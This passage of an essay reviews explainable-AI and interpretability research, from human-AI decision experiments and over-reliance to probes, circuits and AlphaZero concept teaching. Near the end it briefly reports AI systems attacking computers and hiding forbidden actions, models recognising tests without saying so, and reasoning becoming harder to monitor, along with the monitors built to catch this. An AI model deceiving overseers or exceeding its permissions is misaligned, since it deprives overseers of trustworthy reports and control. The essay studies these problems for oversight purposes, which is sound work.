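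The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so explanations had room to improve decisions. The team then fitted a model to the images and generated four kinds of explanation: LIME scores, SHAP scores, the most similar patient with the same predicted label, and the most similar patient with a different one. They measured how much an ideal agent would gain from each explanation without the X-ray. The two kinds based on similar patients carried more information than LIME or SHAP, but all four fell far short of 0.12, so a doctor who looked only at the explanation would miss most of the information in the image.

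These figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about doctors. The "disease" was cardiac dysfunction, which the team inferred from two blood tests and which doctors don't diagnose with the kind of biopsy in the example. The team generated the "human" decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiology reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so these artificial decisions alone would hardly have improved on the base rate. Real doctors would probably have left less room for improvement.

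### Demonstrations on people and on a model audit

The same paper reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people classified texts with an AI's help. In one, they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI's explanation was either a set of similar reviews, a heat map of the words that mattered most, or a fake heat map that highlighted random words. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive or negative, with one of four kinds of highlighting.

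A third demonstration comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to tell from a prompt and a model's continuation which of the two kinds of comments the model had been trained on. The explanation described up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns people can try to interpret.

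| Task | Explanation | Behavioral value, in percentage points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heat map | +10 |
| | Similar reviews | +8 |
| | Random heat map | +7 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −2 to 0 |
| Audit for toxic training | One or two internal features | 0 |
| | Three features | +2 |
| | Four features | +3 |
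| | Five features | +4 |

People were bad at spotting deceptive reviews by themselves. Their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the information that an ideal agent could have used, so explanations could have helped a lot. For the book and beer reviews, almost none of the explanations contained anything useful that people's own decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the study. This is plausible, but they applied it to experiments whose results they already knew.

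The random heat map is harder to explain, because it produced most of the benefit of the real one while revealing nothing about how the model worked. Perhaps people read more carefully when some words stood out, or became more willing to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. Either way, most of the benefit didn't depend on the explanation's content, and a study that compared the real heat map only with no heat map would have missed this.

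In the audit, three features gave an ideal agent all but about 4% of the theoretic value, but the decision-maker gained only two points from them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker left the available information largely unused, and they suggest training people to use it. However, the decision-maker was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a human auditor. Its prompt also identified it as a security analyst only when the features were included, so the small gains may partly reflect that difference in instructions.

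### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. This meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers; Guo and colleagues mistakenly cite it as covering 370 studies. On average, people with AI help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made hardly any difference to either comparison.

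| People with AI help compared with | Explanation shown (142 effect sizes) | No explanation (228 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

The two columns mostly come from different experiments with different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation as well as a randomised comparison would. An average near zero can also result from benefits in some settings and harm in others.

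Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

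A newer analysis looks more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People again did better with help than alone, with an effect size of 0.53, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. The team calls this comparison exploratory, since experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways. The larger gain also doesn't show that explanations improved anyone's judgement, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy.

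### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. To tell better judgement from mere persuasion, a study has to report results separately for right and wrong predictions. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 623 people who had no medical training. Each person looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without the AI.

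| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones.

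The overall benefit then depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is $q$, the written explanation changes accuracy, relative to the bare prediction, by

$$q\,(13.4 - 8.6) - (1-q)\,(21.1 - 14.6) = 4.8\,q - 6.5\,(1-q)$$

With ten of twelve predictions right, the explanation raises accuracy by 2.9 points, which matches the last column. If the effects stayed the same, it would lower accuracy when fewer than about 58% of predictions were right. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm, which doctors don't consider equally bad.

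Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each photograph. Without the AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points and the written explanation raised it by about 18, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians, which the team attributes to their expertise, though people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise matters. The one clear benefit of the written explanations for physicians was that their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

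Other recent experiments also found that explanations influenced people's decisions without significantly improving their accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

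### When explanations have helped

The positive results come mainly from studies of specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with an AI that gave no explanations and 82.7% with one that gave explanations modelled on a dermatologist's reasoning. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

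In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to different kinds of help from GPT-4 on 20 difficult cases. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. The reasoning didn't increase over-reliance. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, about 30% of radiologists followed the AI, whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or little more than a diagnosis.

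Part of this gain may come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removes the cases where AI help made the most difference, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a model that adjusted for correctness. The study is good evidence for using the step-by-step format but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improved anyone's judgement.

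Explanations do not always help experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. A heat map shows where the model found something, and a neurosurgeon may already know where to look. The type of explanation may matter for non-specialists too. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on predicting incomes, in which examples raised accuracy compared with no AI when the AI was right, while feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong.

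A plausible reading is that explanations help when people know enough to check them and haven't already used the information in them. Some researchers go further and say an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree. Telling a doctor that the model is often wrong about a certain kind of patient doesn't verify its answer in a particular case, but it can lead the doctor to rely on their own knowledge at the right moment.

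### Showing evidence for and against

An explanation of a recommendation normally gives only one side. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. One is to help people understand the AI and its reliability, and the other is to encourage them to consider the evidence themselves. Miller proposed a version of the second, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The decision-maker chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the program shows the evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind for skin cancer, which shows what in an image supports or counts against each possible diagnosis.

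Such tools often measure the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and a finding $e$, it is

$$\log \frac{p(e \mid h)}{p(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

If 60% of melanomas but only 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border, an irregular border has a weight of $\log(0.6/0.2) \approx 1.1$ in favour of melanoma. A regular border has a weight of $\log(0.4/0.8) \approx -0.7$, so it counts against melanoma. An ideal agent would gain nothing from these numbers, since a program computes them from the same image. The hope is that real people will use them more critically than they use a recommendation.

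Studies disagree on whether showing people evidence for and against an option improves their decisions. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw such evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation, though under-reliance rose slightly. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that such evidence didn't improve decisions and made people slower, and that many of them looked at it only superficially.

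Withholding the recommendation could also lower accuracy when an AI is much better than the person, as with the fake hotel reviews, because following the AI may then be the most accurate policy. The approach suits people whose own judgement is worth protecting. Listing alternatives isn't enough to protect it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, one group of radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis and its justification were wrong, 80% still followed it.

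A simpler change is to ask for the person's own answer first. When Xu and colleagues showed the AI's answer first, the share of physicians with written explanations who became fully deferential, meaning that they were right only when the AI was right, rose by 19 points. The order made no difference to final accuracy, so the reason for this change is to preserve independent judgement for when the AI fails. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a related suggestion to have users commit to a diagnosis and then use the AI to point out other conditions they should consider.

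### A check before deployment

Guo and colleagues' three quantities give a natural order for testing an explanation, starting with the test that requires the fewest resources. The separate results for right and wrong predictions belong in the last stage.

1. **Describe the decision.** Write down the actions, the states and the utilities. If doctors disagree about the utilities, repeat the calculation for every value they consider reasonable. The state must be something that the records can reveal. "Disease present" qualifies, but "would survive at home" did not in the pneumonia records.
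2. **Calculate the theoretic value** on records held back for testing. If it is small compared with the baseline, an explanation has little to improve.
3. **Collect decisions without the explanation** from a sample of the people who will use the system, and calculate the human-complementary value. If it is close to zero, they already use what the features contain. If it is large, check which explanations supply information that their decisions lack.
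4. **Run a randomised trial.** Show some people the prediction alone, some the prediction with the explanation, and some the prediction with a meaningless imitation, such as a random heat map. Include more wrong predictions than would normally occur, because otherwise there will be too few to measure over-reliance.
5. **Weigh the results** by how often the model will be right in use and by the cost of each kind of error.

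The last step can reverse a conclusion. In the melanoma experiment, the written explanation added 4.8 correct answers per hundred when the AI was right and removed 6.5 per hundred when the AI was wrong. Over a hundred typical cases, that is about 4 extra correct answers and 1.1 extra errors. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose the written explanation. But the hospital should show the prediction alone if each extra error did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each extra correct answer did good. That is plausible when the error is a missed cancer.

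## The three goals in large neural networks

A large language model may take thousands of words as input, and a score for each word seldom explains a long answer, so many researchers study what happens inside the network instead. Their explanations refer to internal activity rather than to features such as income, but people want them for the same three reasons. An engineer may ask which parts of a network produce a certain answer, a chess player may ask what a network has learned about chess, and a company may ask whether a new model is safe enough to release. If someone replaced the network with an equally good one, the answer to the engineer's question could change, but a true statement about chess would still be true. The company's answer also depends on how much risk it accepts.

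### Directions and circuits

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and passes them on. Each position in the list belongs to one neuron. It would be convenient if every neuron stood for one thing, but Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead. A direction $v$ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and its score for an input with activations $z$ is

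$$v \cdot z = v_1 z_1 + v_2 z_2 + \dots + v_d z_d$$

If the score is high for chess positions in which White controls a lot of space and low for others, $v$ may represent that concept. One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a label from the activations. Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the explanations in the audit for toxic training, find directions without labels.

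A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the network's outputs stay the same.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. The lender's model from the worked example, $1.8\,x_1$, never receives an applicant's savings. But savings have a correlation of 0.8 with credit history, so a probe that read only the model's score could explain 64% of the variation in savings. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They replaced the activations $z$ with

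$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the push towards $v$. With a suitable push, AlphaZero's network solved more puzzles on the theme that $v$ was supposed to represent. The gain was largest for directions that had also separated new examples of the theme most accurately.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in the standard way. They found places in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

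*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds a convincing mechanism in it can't be trusted to show what a trained network has learned. Many methods fail this check. Heat maps can look plausible even with randomised weights, and sparse autoencoders find directions that seem meaningful in untrained language models.

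The paper's own experiments use BERT, an older language model. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The test they used is simple:

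$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}$$

If 30 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained model, $\hat p$ is 31/101, or about 0.31. If none do, $\hat p$ is about 0.01.

A random network can do well because its activations still carry information about the input words. Sentences containing "terrible" produce different activations from sentences containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference from its labels. Random copies of BERT also did well when probes predicted each word's part of speech, and only the middle layers of the trained BERT did significantly better. The other layers contain information about grammar, but much of it was already present in the representations of the individual words, so a probe's success there is not evidence that the network computed it.

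Researchers can compare the trained network with a copy whose weights are all random to see whether training made any difference. Randomising a single block of layers shows whether that block matters, and a partly trained copy can show when a pattern appeared. Several of these comparisons take at most one extra run of the network, so the added computation is a poor reason to omit them.

### Stating what an internal explanation has to explain

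To make such claims testable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers specify the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions an explanation must answer, the class of explanations they allow, and the measure of error. The table lists these specifications for a probe and a circuit.

| | Probe | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and inputs | Activations on film reviews | Answers to arithmetic prompts |
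| Questions to answer | Is this review positive? | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is disabled? |
| Explanations allowed | Linear functions of the activations | Subsets of the network's components and connections |
| Measure of error | Share of wrong labels | Distance between the outputs of the circuit and the full network |

An explanation $e$ is then a small model that answers questions about the network, and its quality is its average error over the questions $q$:

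$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\bigr]$$

If the best explanation in the class has a large error, the class is wrong for this network. A harder problem is when several incompatible explanations have the same small error. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy an input of 1, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Disabling a component sets it to 0.

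| Explanation | Disable everything outside the circuit | Disable only A | Disable only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does the work | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| B does the work | 1 (right) | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| Either is enough | 1 (right) | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |

All three explanations pass the usual test for circuits, shown in the first column of predictions. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small and the correct explanation is larger. Disabling one component at a time does single out the explanation in the last row. The paper works through a similar case and argues that large networks contain many such redundant pathways, so a circuit that passes the usual test may be one of many that do. When the tests leave more than one explanation, researchers should report all of them.

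This goes further than treating explanations as statistics of a function, because saying that a component carries out a step also implies what would happen if someone changed that component. Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, but they have to report the choice, so readers can see when a circuit has outperformed only a short list of alternatives. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm needs this information as much as anyone, because that belief is justified only if the evidence rules out the other candidates.

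### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

For the descriptive goal, an internal direction is useful only if it corresponds to something outside the network. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* does not have to show this correspondence, because its five-step procedure treats the network as a whole. Researchers who want to learn from the network's parts need evidence that those parts correspond to something outside it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the AlphaZero study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence by trying to teach people what they had found.

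AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that looks ahead along many lines of play. Its training used no human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that probes could find many human chess concepts in its network. But these probes need labels, so they find only concepts that people already have.

To find new ones, Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so these positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late. For each position, the team compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected, on the assumption that some concept explains the choice. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$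 moves of a rejected line. The program solves

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

At every step, the concept must score at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected one. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small makes most of the weights zero, which removes irrelevant information. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the inequalities, so a working program has to exclude that solution. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

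Many directions found this way are useless because they fit a single position or repeat a known idea. The team therefore tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. They collected new positions that satisfied the same inequalities. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

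The team then filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each group. They kept a concept only if, however many directions they used, those from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original directions.

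The word "novel" is too strong for the ideas that passed this filter. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter detects ideas that are rare in human games as AlphaZero represents them. A grandmaster may understand such an idea but seldom get the chance to use it. The teaching experiment with people is therefore more important evidence.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

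Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random and never labelled the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

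| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the protection of Black's king, which makes up for the time the detour appears to waste. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

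Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. One failure involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this is hard to reconcile with their own counts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. These counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, calculated across concepts in the usual way, so the gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. That is still fairly good evidence of improvement, but much weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

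It is less clear what the players learned. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, they may simply have begun to look for stranger moves. The team acknowledges this possibility but thinks it less likely because these players search for unusual ideas all the time. The experiment with student networks controlled for it by training some students on random positions, but the experiment with people had no such control. If a second group of grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's play in random positions and then attempted the same puzzles, the difference between the groups would have measured the effect of the concepts.

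The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, not success at chess. AlphaZero is stronger than any human, so its move is usually better, but it may also have tendencies that another equally strong program lacks. The replacement test suggests a simple check, which is to see whether such a program chooses the same moves. This is easy in chess, but in medicine or biology, a team that extracted an unfamiliar concept from a network would need an experiment to find out whether it was true.

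### Geography in a language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats an experiment from earlier work by Gurnee and Tegmark. Researchers fed place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. They then compared the probe's predictions with the true coordinates of places it had not seen in training.

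The model had learned only from text, but the probe explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates from just the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer processes them. When the researchers kept these embeddings and randomised all the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. In the trained model, the figure rose slightly through the later layers and ended about 25 standard deviations above that of the randomised versions.

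The appropriate comparison depends on the goal. Someone who wants to know whether ordinary text contains information about where places are can compare the probe with guessing, and the 45% shows that it does. The later layers contributed little to this result, but that doesn't matter here because the embeddings are also a product of training on text. Someone who wants to know what the later layers compute should count only their improvement over random layers, which is much smaller. The 45% is therefore evidence about the data and doesn't show that the network builds a map in its layers.

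The result is modest as a discovery because people already know where cities are, and the probe needed true coordinates for training. But it does show that a check against the world requires a quantity that someone can measure independently of the network and cases that the probe has not seen.

### Judging explanations by the actions they enable

A company deciding whether to release a model may have no use for a circuit, however accurate. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions with a purpose outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or more accurate, and if people would not have taken those actions without the insights. This definition is close to the value-of-information framework,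 which also compares decisions made with and without an explanation.

Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is at the bottom of this scale, and instructions that an engineer could follow are at the top. Validation is how well the evidence supports the action's usefulness. A paper that proposes a precise way to verify a scientific model without trying it is concrete but unvalidated. Orgad and colleagues rate the chess study highly on both dimensions because it specified what to teach and then measured whether people learned it.

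Orgad and colleagues' most uncomfortable evidence concerns steering, which means making a language model behave in a chosen way. A benchmark called AxBench compared interpretability-based steering methods, such as pushing the model's activations along a direction, with prompting and with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. Prompting and fine-tuning are simpler, and they often did better. Interpretability researchers had frequently missed this because they compared their methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

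There are successes too, such as in robot learning, where researchers estimated how much each training example helped or harmed the robot's performance. They removed the harmful examples and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Here an explanation clearly changed a decision, and the result is easy to compare with training on all the data.

The steering results matter only to someone whose aim is to change behaviour. For an auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden fault, prompting the model is a poor alternative, because the auditor doubts that its answers are reliable. A method that is useless for one decision can be valuable for another, so Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to say who would act on their results. A developer may need to know which training data to remove, a doctor whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, and a regulator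 whether a whole system complies with the rules.

### A team that changed its goal

Anthropic's interpretability team recently changed its priorities. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, its main long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritizes work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

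One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions in real incidents, and investigators need to know what led a particular model to act as it did on a particular occasion.

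The new aim allows researchers to ignore most of the network if a method reliably reveals the few things that someone has to act on, whereas any unexplained part was a failure under the old aim. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses monitors built on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

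*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, which consists of two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a fluent description may be wrong.

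This is a serious defect for someone who wants a faithful account of the network. An investigator can tolerate it more easily, because a description that suggests where to look is useful if other methods can confirm it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not said so. The team checked these findings with independent methods. They also had AI agents use the tool to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, whereas steering methods often fail such comparisons with a real alternative.

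Other methods have also changed to suit the new purpose. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a "lens" that reads out which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Their version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This helped the lens show the intermediate results the model used in its reasoning, though discarding groups would make no sense in a complete description of a network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe this as preliminary.

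Before Anthropic changed its approach, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly.

### The value of understanding without a known use

David Bau, an interpretability researcher, has defended curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Two past examples give this some support. Researchers studying small language models found induction heads, components that help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Orgad and colleagues report that this discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of network whose predecessors had no such mechanism. Researchers who did early work on how language models store facts recommended no action either, but their findings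 led others to methods for editing those facts.

Orgad and colleagues reply that not every project has to be useful at once, but the field should keep track of what its findings make possible. This compromise is reasonable because a list of famous successes doesn't show how many exploratory projects led nowhere. But a reviewer who applies actionability to each paper separately could still reject a future discovery like induction heads, so the standard suits a research programme better than a single early result.

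Giving up on full understanding could also be premature. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In the image model that had convinced many of them, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models and finds that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". In one of its results, as summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The same commentator points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether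 this holds for their models, whose architectures are secret.

Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its requirements because the work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them, but the exemption ends when someone relies on the result. Before an auditor uses descriptions of neurons to judge a model, someone should check that the same procedure doesn't produce equally convincing descriptions for a network with random weights.
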